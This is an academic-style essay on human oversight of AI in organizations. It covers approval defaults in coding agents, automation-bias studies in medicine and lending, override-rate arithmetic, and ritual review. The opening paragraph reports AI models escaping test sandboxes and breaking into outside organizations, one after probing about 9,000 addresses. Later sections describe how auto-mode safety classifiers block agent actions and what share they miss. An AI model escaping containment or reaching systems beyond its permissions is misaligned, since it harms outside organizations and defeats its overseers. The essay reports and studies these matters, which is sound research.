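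On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI's models were responsible, having escaped from a closed test environment that was meant to have no internet access. In late July, OpenAI's rival Anthropic admitted that its own models had broken into three outside organizations during tests because its developers had set the tests up incorrectly. Vedomosti's *Нейросети спутали госдеп и довели директора до увольнения* (2026) adds that in one of these cases the model tried about 9,000 internet addresses before it found an unprotected site, then stopped when it recognized that it was on the real internet.

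The timing fits a reaction to the news. VentureBeat's August respondents answered after both disclosures, whereas at least some of the July respondents may have answered before them. Haunschild and Miner also found that firms learn from salient outcomes, and a widely reported failure is that kind of outcome. The respondents cannot have been reacting to the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, because Plumb notes that he published it in September.

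However, the incidents were a poor test of human approval, because the models escaped from laboratory tests and an engineer who approves software changes at an insurer would not have stopped them. A manager who looked closely at the incidents might have tightened agents' access instead. TechRadar's *Why agentic AI is no longer a free magic tool*, by an executive of the security company HackerOne, cites later incidents at OpenAI in recommending strict permissions and alerts when an agent behaves unexpectedly. If the July disclosures did lead companies to keep human approval, it was probably because they made agents in general seem less safe.

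VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, which covers the July survey, reports that organizations whose agents had passed tests and then failed customers trusted automated testing less, yet were moving faster toward autonomy. VentureBeat interprets this as evidence that failure speeds up the removal of people. It is at least as likely that companies with many agents both have more failures and are further along in automating, in which case the failures did not cause the automation.

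Imitation is the weakest of the three explanations for the August result. Companies would have had to see others keeping human approval and then follow them, and there was little time for that. VentureBeat had also reported on 23 July that two-thirds of organizations already allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, so any August respondents who copied that majority would have raised the share. Some of the fall probably comes from the different sample, and news that reached every company at once could account for the rest. A September survey of the same people would have helped, but VentureBeat does not seem to have published a later survey.

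### Larger surveys and sharper swings

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), between 54% (for standalone generative tools) and 59% (for chatbots and virtual agents) said that their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. These percentages include both systems that people monitor and systems that nobody checks, so they do not show how many companies have abandoned oversight. In the same survey, 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, which suggests that less checking takes place than formal approval would indicate.

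That survey covers one moment, and comparing it with earlier ones would be misleading because they measured different things. In July 2025, a survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes by themselves. In January 2026, Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) described research by Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software, in which people verified more than two-thirds of agents' decisions. The three surveys measured trust, the share of decisions that people check, and what systems can do without approval, so they don't show a rise from 6% to more than half.

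A similar question asked twice can also get very different answers. PYMNTS (2026) reported that 98.3% of chief product officers at large companies refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, and 63.3% did so in November. That change is larger than VentureBeat's and in the opposite direction. PYMNTS's *Half of Automated Firms Move Fast on Agentic AI* describes an October report in the same series that surveyed 60 chief product officers. If the other two panels were the same size, the percentages correspond to 59 people and then 38, so a difference of 21 answers would account for the apparent shift in opinion among large companies.

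The conditions in a survey question matter as much as the size of the sample. In August 2026, the same month as VentureBeat's more cautious result, the cloud services company Caylent published *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), based on a survey it had commissioned of 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada. Of these leaders, 59.5% said their organizations already ran agents autonomously in production. The 98% in the title are those who could name some conditions under which they would let agents make changes autonomously. Caylent's technology chief said that speed comes from letting "humans in the loop" approve agents' actions rapidly. A leader could therefore be among the 98% and still insist on conditions that VentureBeat's respondents might have described as keeping human approval.

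Expectations for later years are also open to interpretation. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, but with people overseeing them. This would be a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, which keeps the norm of human authority in place, at least formally. A manager could easily miss the part about oversight and copy only the autonomy.

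## Software suppliers and default settings

A firm can also end up with less human review without copying anyone. If its programmers use an AI coding agent, the supplier has already chosen a default for when the agent stops to ask for permission, and that setting applies until somebody changes it. Many organizations buy the same few agents, so a default that most of them leave alone becomes their common practice. DiMaggio and Powell counted suppliers as part of an organizational field, but in 1983 few suppliers could send out an update that changed their customers' practices overnight.

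### Three theories of how software makes organizations alike

Caplan and boyd, in *Isomorphism through algorithms* (2018), studied news publishers that relied on Facebook for readers. Facebook's News Feed algorithm chose which stories people saw, and many publishers changed their work when Facebook changed the algorithm. In 2013 it favored stories with many likes and comments, so sites that wrote headlines to attract clicks did well. In August 2014 Facebook began to factor in how long people spent reading an article after clicking on it. Upworthy, a site known for such headlines, lost 46% of its traffic from Facebook in two months. Eli Pariser, who ran the site, then moved its measure of success toward reading time.

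Caplan and boyd interpret this as coercive pressure from a company that publishers depended on. Frequent changes also created uncertainty, which encouraged publishers to copy those that had adapted well. Journalists also came under pressure to work with audience metrics, though the paper leaves open how much of that was due to Facebook. The traffic figures, which come from press reports and the companies themselves, show that publishers had a strong reason to adapt. They don't measure how alike publishers became, and Caplan and boyd note that some responded less than others.

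Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, argue that AI can also make organizations alike. Some AI products learn from all their customers' data and then choose whatever most often achieves the goal that the developers set, so each customer gets a practice that suits the average customer. Endacott and Leonardi call this isomorphism "endogenous" because it comes from software within the organization rather than from outside influences such as regulators, professions and rivals.

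Endacott and Leonardi's example is an AI assistant that schedules meetings. They interviewed five of its developers and 15 users, and spoke to 13 of the users again six to nine months later. Users said that the assistant filled their calendars until their weeks resembled those of a salesperson or recruiter. A significant share of its customers were salespeople, and the developers had trained it to arrange as many meetings as possible. One user, who managed company partnerships for a government, complained, "The robot doesn't know that I'm hungry and need a break." Users' impressions of one product cannot establish that whole organizations became alike. Endacott and Leonardi concede that they may have described "mere spread", in which a practice becomes common without becoming an institution.

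Galang, Nylund and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim, in *Algorithmic Isomorphism*. They define algorithmic isomorphism as a process in which deep learning algorithms, rather than people, determine the form that organizations take. They expect data-centric logic to displace human reasoning in organizations' decisions. The claim is theoretical, and a supplier's approval setting would test it poorly because people at the supplier choose the setting.

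An approval default doesn't quite fit the other two accounts either. Like the News Feed, it gives one company influence over many others, but publishers had to work out how to respond to Facebook. A customer can adopt a default by doing nothing. The default takes effect inside the organization, as the scheduling assistant's choices do, but no model has to learn it from customers' data.

### What coding agents ask before they act

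Coding agents are a useful case because their suppliers publish detailed documentation. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally required the user to approve every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative in the first half of 2026, called this default "purposefully conservative." In auto mode, a second AI model checks actions in the user's place, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking the rest. Auto mode began as an option and became the default within months.

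| Period | Default for interactive sessions in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 2025 and early 2026 | The user approves file changes and commands. |
| From 14 August 2026 | Auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans; still optional for large enterprises and customers of cloud providers. |
| By November 2026 | Auto mode on every plan and provider in terminals and the VS Code editor, except for organizations with a special configuration for US health privacy law. |

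According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can read and edit most files in its working folder without a check by the classifier. The classifier normally allows it to upload code to the project it is working on. By default, it blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud data in bulk, sending sensitive data to outsiders and merging code changes that no person has approved. Auto mode thus removes the person from most individual steps but still requires one to approve changes before they become part of a shared product. The user can lift many of the default blocks by naming the exact action they want.

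OpenAI set different limits on its own agent, Codex. For projects under version control (which lets people undo changes), the setting recommended in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* in June 2026 allowed Codex to edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. Codex had to ask before it edited anything outside the folder or used the network. Those requests went to the user unless somebody had turned on Auto-review, in which a second AI agent judges them. OpenAI justified Auto-review partly by pointing to the drawbacks of agents that stop every few minutes to wait for permission.

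In early summer 2026, a company's programmers might approve dozens of routine commands a day or almost none, depending on which agent the company had bought. By autumn, Claude Code no longer required most of those approvals. The two suppliers may have influenced each other, or both may have responded to customers who disliked the interruptions.

### What an administrator can change

An administrator can reverse most of these choices. In Claude Code, they can make manual approval the organization's default, but programmers can still switch to auto mode during a session unless the administrator disables it. The administrator can also require a prompt for particular commands, or forbid them in every mode. The software goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and the administrator cannot change those limits.

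OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. An administrator can let programmers choose who reviews requests or require automatic review, which prevents programmers from approving requests themselves. However, if an administrator sets requirements through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex runs without them when it cannot download them and has no valid saved copy.

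These controls matter only if somebody uses them. A bank with a security department probably has someone who reads about changes to defaults, but a design studio with six programmers may not. Claude Code does show users a notice the first time the new default puts them in auto mode. It also makes manual approval easy to leave, even for users who chose it, because the prompt to approve a command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

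### Anthropic's evidence for changing the default

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites "approval fatigue," the problem Amazon's engineers described, as a reason for the feature. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behavior the study was measuring, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

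The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that auto mode's classifier missed, so a human check of everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943. People might do better, though, if the software prompted them less often.

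Anthropic designed this comparison and benefits from the result, because an agent that runs for hours without stopping is a more attractive product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no customers or data of their own to lose. The experiment is still good evidence that frequent prompts provide weak protection, but it is much weaker evidence about a reviewer who sees a few important decisions a day. The type of question also seems to matter. In Anthropic's own usage data, users rejected only 3% of requests to take individual actions, but 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably requests for a better plan rather than safety objections, but they show that users were reading the plans.

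### Approval and interruption in practice

Many users had stopped approving each action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined interactive use of Claude Code by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

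Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and intervenes when something goes wrong. A user who approves fewer steps is therefore not necessarily supervising less, and may have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

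The data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The two rates describe users with similar experience, but not necessarily the same sessions, so the people who approved everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupted. Not every interruption is oversight, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more help. Anthropic adds that the old default pushed beginners toward approval, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting they had never wanted.

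The study also covered agents that Anthropic's customers had built. In a sample of 998,481 actions by such agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the actions, and manual checks showed that the model sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person, so the true shares are probably lower. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test the result. Anthropic cautions that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

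All of this describes behavior before auto mode became the default. Until then, if a session ran without prompts, someone had usually chosen that setting. Now the user may simply have kept the default, so a rise in automatic approval would no longer be good evidence of growing trust.

### Is a default a fourth pressure?

A default resembles coercive pressure because customers depend on the supplier and do not decide what it ships. But coercion requires a penalty for refusing, and a Claude Code customer can restore manual approval by changing a setting, at no loss except time. The publishers in Caplan and boyd's study could not restore the old News Feed, so coercion better describes cases like theirs, where customers cannot change that part of the product.

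An organization can keep a default without knowing what any other organization does, but imitation can help the default last. Anthropic's announcement names Adobe and three other companies whose teams already use auto mode, which gives a hesitant manager someone to copy. One of them, Garner Health, had deliberately turned it on for all 550 employees. A manager may also assume that the supplier's engineers know best, which looks more like normative pressure than imitation.

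The best reason to treat defaults as a separate mechanism is that they can make organizations alike without those organizations deciding anything. The three pressures from the 1983 paper can then explain why an organization keeps or changes a setting. If defaults matter most, review practices should differ by supplier rather than by industry, so a bank and a games studio with the same agent would resemble each other more than two banks with different agents. Another test is whether organizations restore human approval after a supplier removes it as the default. Those that consider it proper should restore it, and those that had it only because it was the default should not. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many organizations restored manual approval after August 2026.

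Existing evidence suggests that a default has limited influence when it slows people down. When manual approval was still the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A default that saves effort may last longer, since fewer people have a reason to look for the setting.

### What a regulator could do with this

A rule about defaults could change practice in many organizations at once. It would also be easy to enforce, because a regulator can install a product and check its default settings, whereas compliance with New York's hiring law was hard to check from outside. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight does not specify which mode a high-risk system must start in, and an ordinary coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. A similar rule could matter more for software that screens job applicants or scores loans.

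Requiring approval of every action would probably be a mistake, at least for coding agents. Many users would switch it off, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, not prescribe how they do it. This advice serves the company's interests, since a stricter rule would force it to redesign its product, but its data support the narrower point about constant approval. Anthropic's approach would also be harder to inspect, because an inspector can check a setting in minutes but would need much longer to judge whether someone is able to intervene.

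A regulator could instead require a human decision by default for a short list of consequential actions, such as refusing a loan, and require the supplier to warn customers before changing that default. Anthropic has promised its enterprise administrators such a warning for auto mode, so requiring one seems feasible. Neither requirement would guarantee that the person making the decision pays attention.

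Companies that use the same default also share its weaknesses. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Programmers who review commands badly make different mistakes from one another, but a type of command that gets past the classifier in one company can get past it in every company that uses the same version. The supplier can also correct such a mistake everywhere with one update, if somebody notices it.

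## Human review as a ritual

A person may approve AI decisions because a regulator demands it, because a profession expects it or because the software prompts for approval by default. In each case the review can become a ritual with little power to change the outcome. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, complained in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that companies say "human-in-the-loop" the way they say "sign this form", and nobody reads the form. A log of approvals looks much the same whether the reviewer thought about each case or just clicked.

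### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that the usual focus on policy–practice decoupling, the gap that Meyer and Rowan described, hides a second kind, means–ends decoupling, that is more common and more consequential. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out its policy, but the activity has little to do with the goal.

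Suppose a bank requires a loan officer to examine every application that its AI system recommends refusing. If the officers confirm all the day's refusals at five o'clock with one click, the bank is not carrying out its policy and needs to supervise them. If they spend ten minutes on each file, the bank is carrying out its policy, but they may still miss errors. The model may have misread an applicant's income, and if the file contains only the figures that the model used, the officers would confirm the mistake. The bank would need to show them the applicant's payslips too.

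An inspector can spot the first problem in the logs, because nobody can read 60 files in a second. The second problem is harder to detect, and strict rules can make it worse. If a regulator required ten minutes per case, banks would have officers spend ten minutes on each one, and officers could no longer move quickly through easy files to spend an hour on a hard one.

Bromley and Powell connected means–ends decoupling to growing demands for accountability. Organizations must monitor and evaluate activities whose effects are hard to trace, so they grow more complex internally, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their core goals. A bank might add a committee to oversee its reviewers and redesign the approval form every year without learning whether the reviewers catch errors.

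Human review can become a ritual without managers intending it. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) used 359 interviews to study 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. Managers did so deliberately when outsiders knew less than the firm did. When outsiders wanted incompatible things, decoupling emerged without a plan, depending on how far managers agreed about what was happening around them. Both conditions apply to human review of AI. Outsiders rarely see the reviewers at work, and a bank's regulator wants careful decisions while its customers want fast ones. So evidence that a firm's review is empty doesn't prove that anyone meant to fake it.

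### Overriding the AI and still discriminating

In 2022 Ben Green published a review of 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He compared what the policies expected of people with what research showed people could do. He concluded that people could not reliably provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore made it easier for governments to justify flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. Much of the research available to him came from laboratory tasks, often with paid online participants. Researchers have since tested many more professionals and followed some of them at work. Their results support his demand for evidence better than his general conclusion, because reviewers help in some tasks and fail badly in others.

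*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes one of the larger experiments, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each person had done. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and favored men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version excluded both inputs.

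Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two of these people, as if hiring or lending. About a third decided alone, a third saw recommendations from the fair AI and a third saw recommendations from the generic AI. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on the performance of one of the people they had chosen.

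Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade favored one applicant by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still influenced them. Without AI, they favored women. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a bias against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. Participants' own preferences mattered as much with AI as without it.

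Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these reviewers suffered from algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore an algorithm's advice, and not from automation bias. Counting only their disagreements with the algorithm would have made them look independent. This is means–ends decoupling in a laboratory, since people used their power to override the algorithm but this did not prevent discrimination. The 13 professionals who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

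Choosing between two strangers for a few euros is different from reviewing a refusal at work. Real employers also rarely warn reviewers that their software may discriminate, and without that warning, reviewers might have even less reason to resist its recommendations.

### When the advice is wrong

Medical researchers have tested automation bias more directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

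| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. According to the review, these percentages shouldn't be applied to practice, because no real AI product was involved. Wrong suggestions were also probably far more common than a hospital would tolerate. It's unclear which way this biases the result, since doctors may be less alert to errors they almost never see.

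Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

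A reviewer can also know the right answer and not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee doctors on simulated breast-imaging cases. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainees had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. So a bank that asked its officers to write down their own assessments would also need to check whether their final decisions matched. Warnings don't reliably help either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that in experiments with chest X-rays, clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

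But some reviewers do improve on the software. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared how well an AI system and radiologists detected pulmonary embolisms, blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. Against a reference standard, the AI alone made 43 errors, the radiologists alone made 29, and the two together made seven. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, while the radiologists more often missed clots, so each could correct the other's mistakes. A radiologist can also check the spot the AI marked for a clot, whereas a loan officer who has only the model's inputs has no comparable evidence to check.

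### Radiologists at work

One of the most quoted field studies covers 32,501 scans for the same condition. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that the study took place at Northwell, a New York health system, and that radiologists who had seen the AI's result agreed with it in 98% of cases. Expert chest radiologists reviewed the disagreements and, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them and with the AI in 11.3%. If the disagreements were exactly 2% of scans, there were about 650, and the reviewers sided with the original radiologist in nearly 580.

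The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes the 2% as cases in which radiologists "overrode" the tool and treats them as proof of what human judgment adds. This is fair for the disagreements, but the experts adjudicated only those. An error that the AI and the radiologist shared, such as when a reviewer accepts wrong advice, would have counted as agreement. "Overrode" is also a generous word, because radiologists interpret the scan themselves and would have made a diagnosis without any AI, whereas a loan officer usually starts from the recommendation.

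*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans at a large academic health system. Between 2019 and 2022, the system's hospitals introduced an AI tool for detecting lung clots. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilized.

The radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either account, and they add a third possibility, that hospitals reward doctors for agreeing because a missed clot creates liability. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot stayed near 10% and patients' death rates barely changed. These figures are reassuring about the hospitals' overall results, but they are too coarse to show whether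 radiologists were right to accept more of the flags. Follow-up scans don't settle the question either, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and treatment may have dissolved a clot by then.

The radiologists also didn't converge on one way of reviewing, although they shared an employer. After five years with the same tool, some still rejected about half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Chance probably explains part of this difference, since the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans read a median of seven and would have seen very few flags.

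### The arithmetic of override rates

A reviewer's override rate doesn't show how many of an AI's errors the reviewer catches, though an organization with no independent check on its AI may try to judge reviewers by it. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 300 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 180 of the 300 and wrongly overturns about 48 of the 9,700 good ones, for a total of 228 overrides, or 2.3%. A second reviewer who overturns 228 recommendations at random has the same override rate but catches only about seven of the 300 errors.

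| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Good recommendations overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 180 | 48 | 2.3% | 168 |
| Random | 7 | 221 | 2.3% | 514 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 300 |

The careful and the random reviewer have identical override rates, but the random one leaves three times as many wrong decisions and does more harm than one who approves everything. The override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones the reviewer overturns, and *f* is the share of good ones the reviewer overturns. For the careful reviewer, that is 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.005. Many combinations of *c* and *f* give the same total, so nobody can infer the quality of the review from the override rate.

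The override rate also depends on the model. If a better model made only 100 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations, the same reviewer would catch 60 of them and wrongly overturn about 50 good recommendations, an override rate of 1.1%. The review would be as careful as before, but it would remove only about ten wrong decisions overall. If the model made fewer than about 83 mistakes, the reviewer would introduce more errors than they fixed. The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful, so a hospital could sensibly accept extra false alarms to avoid a missed clot.

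Real data show the same ambiguity. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists hovered over the image that had triggered an alert, a rough sign of attention to the AI. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts and those who hovered over about 45% both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings, while the group in between agreed with 91%. They interpret this as two kinds of disagreement, in which some radiologists bypass the AI and others vet it closely. Rejection rates alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

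Comparisons between tools are also unreliable. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found that the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 84% of 650 examinations. The specialist who reviewed the discrepancies agreed with the report in all but two. The rate at Northwell was only 2%, even though the experts mostly sided with the radiologists in both studies. The lung nodule study left more room for disagreement because it also compared the number, size and location of nodules.

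### Planted errors

Checking a sample of overrides can help distinguish careful reviewers from random ones. In the example, 79% of the careful reviewer's overrides are right, against 3% of the random reviewer's. But this check would not find the 120 errors that the careful reviewer missed. To find those, somebody would have to recheck accepted recommendations, about 80 for each mistake found.

A quicker test is to insert recommendations that the organization knows to be wrong into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer stops. With 20 planted errors, we'd expect the careful reviewer to catch about 12, while the random reviewer would have only about one chance in a hundred of catching three or more. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same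 idea.

The method also works for refused loans, where a bank never finds out whether a real refusal was a mistake. The bank can invent an application with a misread income and see whether an officer notices. The invented cases must have no real consequences, and they must look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to recognize them. The test still covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. It also needs some recommendations known to be correct, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

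*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The reviewer therefore has to decide before seeing the AI's result, which takes extra time. Organizations should also check what happens after an override, because a reviewer may catch every planted error and still have no effect if a manager routinely reinstates the AI's decision.

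### Why ritual review lasts

Ritual review is cheap because it needs few staff. A bank officer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. At ten minutes per case, the bank would need more than eight times as many officers, and customers would see no difference on the day they applied.

Outsiders mostly judge the procedure, as Meyer and Rowan expected, because they can see that a person signed but not whether the review affected the decision. Planting errors in the cases could show whether reviewers catch them, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a poor result against the organization. Some firms also need a human reviewer for legal reasons, such as employers who rely on one to stay outside New York's hiring law.

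A human reviewer also gives an organization someone to blame when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, even one they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organization behind it.

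In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators blamed the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety management and its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not only a scapegoat, because she had failed to watch the road, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, and people do that job badly.

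A loan officer with 400 cases a day could take the blame for a discriminatory refusal in much the same way. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that rules requiring a human overseer work partly as a managerial tool for distributing accountability and liability. Their effect depends on whether the law treats the person as the final decision-maker, the operator of a system or an input to a supply chain. He finds it hard to understand why human oversight remains the accepted approach when, in his reading, studies consistently indicate that it does not improve performance. The lung-clot results above contradict that reading for at least one task. Where review does not improve performance, its use in assigning blame would help explain why organizations keep it.

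Blame can also make reviewers more careful if they have a real chance to check the work, as lawyers do with citations. Reviewers become a crumple zone when they are held responsible but lack the time, information or authority to act on that responsibility.

### Could more regulation reduce control?

If oversight rules only produced empty procedures, they would waste money but leave control where it was. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes a stronger claim. As regulatory pressure on complex AI grows, he argues, organizations may become more formally governed while losing effective control over their systems. He proposes four mechanisms:

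- **Fragmented authority.** Legal, compliance, risk, ethics and technology departments each receive part of the responsibility, so no one clearly has the power to decide.
- **Symbolic governance.** Organizations add visible committees and policies that have no veto over what the AI does.
- **Externalized control.** Firms turn to outside suppliers for AI and for tools to manage compliance, but remain accountable for systems that they can't fully inspect or change.
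- **Authority paralysis.** Layers of approval and fear of liability delay action when something goes wrong.

A bank officer, for example, might notice on Monday that the lending model is refusing everyone from one postcode. Before the new rules, she would have called the manager who ran the model. Now she would file an incident report, compliance would ask the legal department whether the pattern counts as a risk under the AI Act, the vendor would want a formal request, and the model would still be refusing people on Friday.

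Frimpong makes clear that the paper argues for inversion but doesn't test it. He doesn't claim that inversion happens everywhere, nor does he argue against regulation. He cites evidence that many AI governance roles are advisory and poorly established, but ordinary decoupling predicts this too. To support inversion, researchers would have to show that control was stronger before the rules arrived.

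Only part of the theory makes that stronger claim. The proposition about symbolic governance is that structures grow without a proportionate gain in control, which is compatible with a small gain. The one about suppliers concerns dependence on outside technology, but a firm may buy its AI from a vendor whether or not anyone regulates it. Another is that inversion is more likely in organizations with extensive formal governance and weak operational authority. This is close to circular, since the paper also lists that combination as the sign of inversion. The stronger claim rests mainly on fragmentation and paralysis, where the added procedure itself takes power from someone who had it.

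Researchers could test those two by measuring how long banks take to suspend a faulty model, and how many people have to agree, before and after the high-risk duties of the AI Act apply in December 2027. They would also need a comparison group, because firms with the most complicated AI tend to face the most rules and would find their systems hard to control even without them.

The design of a rule probably matters more than the number of rules. If a bank gave its overseers the authority that Article 26 of the AI Act requires, identifiable people would hold power. The World Economic Forum reports that Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. If the officer in the example could switch the model to manual decisions on Monday and file her report afterwards, the same compliance department would do much less damage.

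### When a ritual becomes real

Decoupling can also be temporary. In a 2010 study, András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a new budgeting system for show, while officials went on allocating money much as before. To make the system look credible, the agency hired people with the right training, who believed in the system. As they gained influence, the agency's actual decisions moved closer to its official method.

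The same could happen with staff hired to oversee AI. A company may appoint an AI governance officer because customers ask for one in their questionnaires, and the officer may then want to know what the reviewers are catching. But Tilcsik's newcomers gained influence over the decisions themselves. An officer with as little say as the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed may take the job seriously for years and change little.

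Pressure can also come from above. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an American elementary school for a study also published in 2010. The school had long accepted accountability in principle while teachers ran their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal arrived with a mandate to enforce it and monitored their work closely. Hallett called this "recoupling", which means tightening the loose links between policy and practice. Teachers lost their sense of what their work meant and what others expected of them, and the school went through a period of turmoil. Each study covers a single organization, so the two show that rituals can become real but not how often they do.

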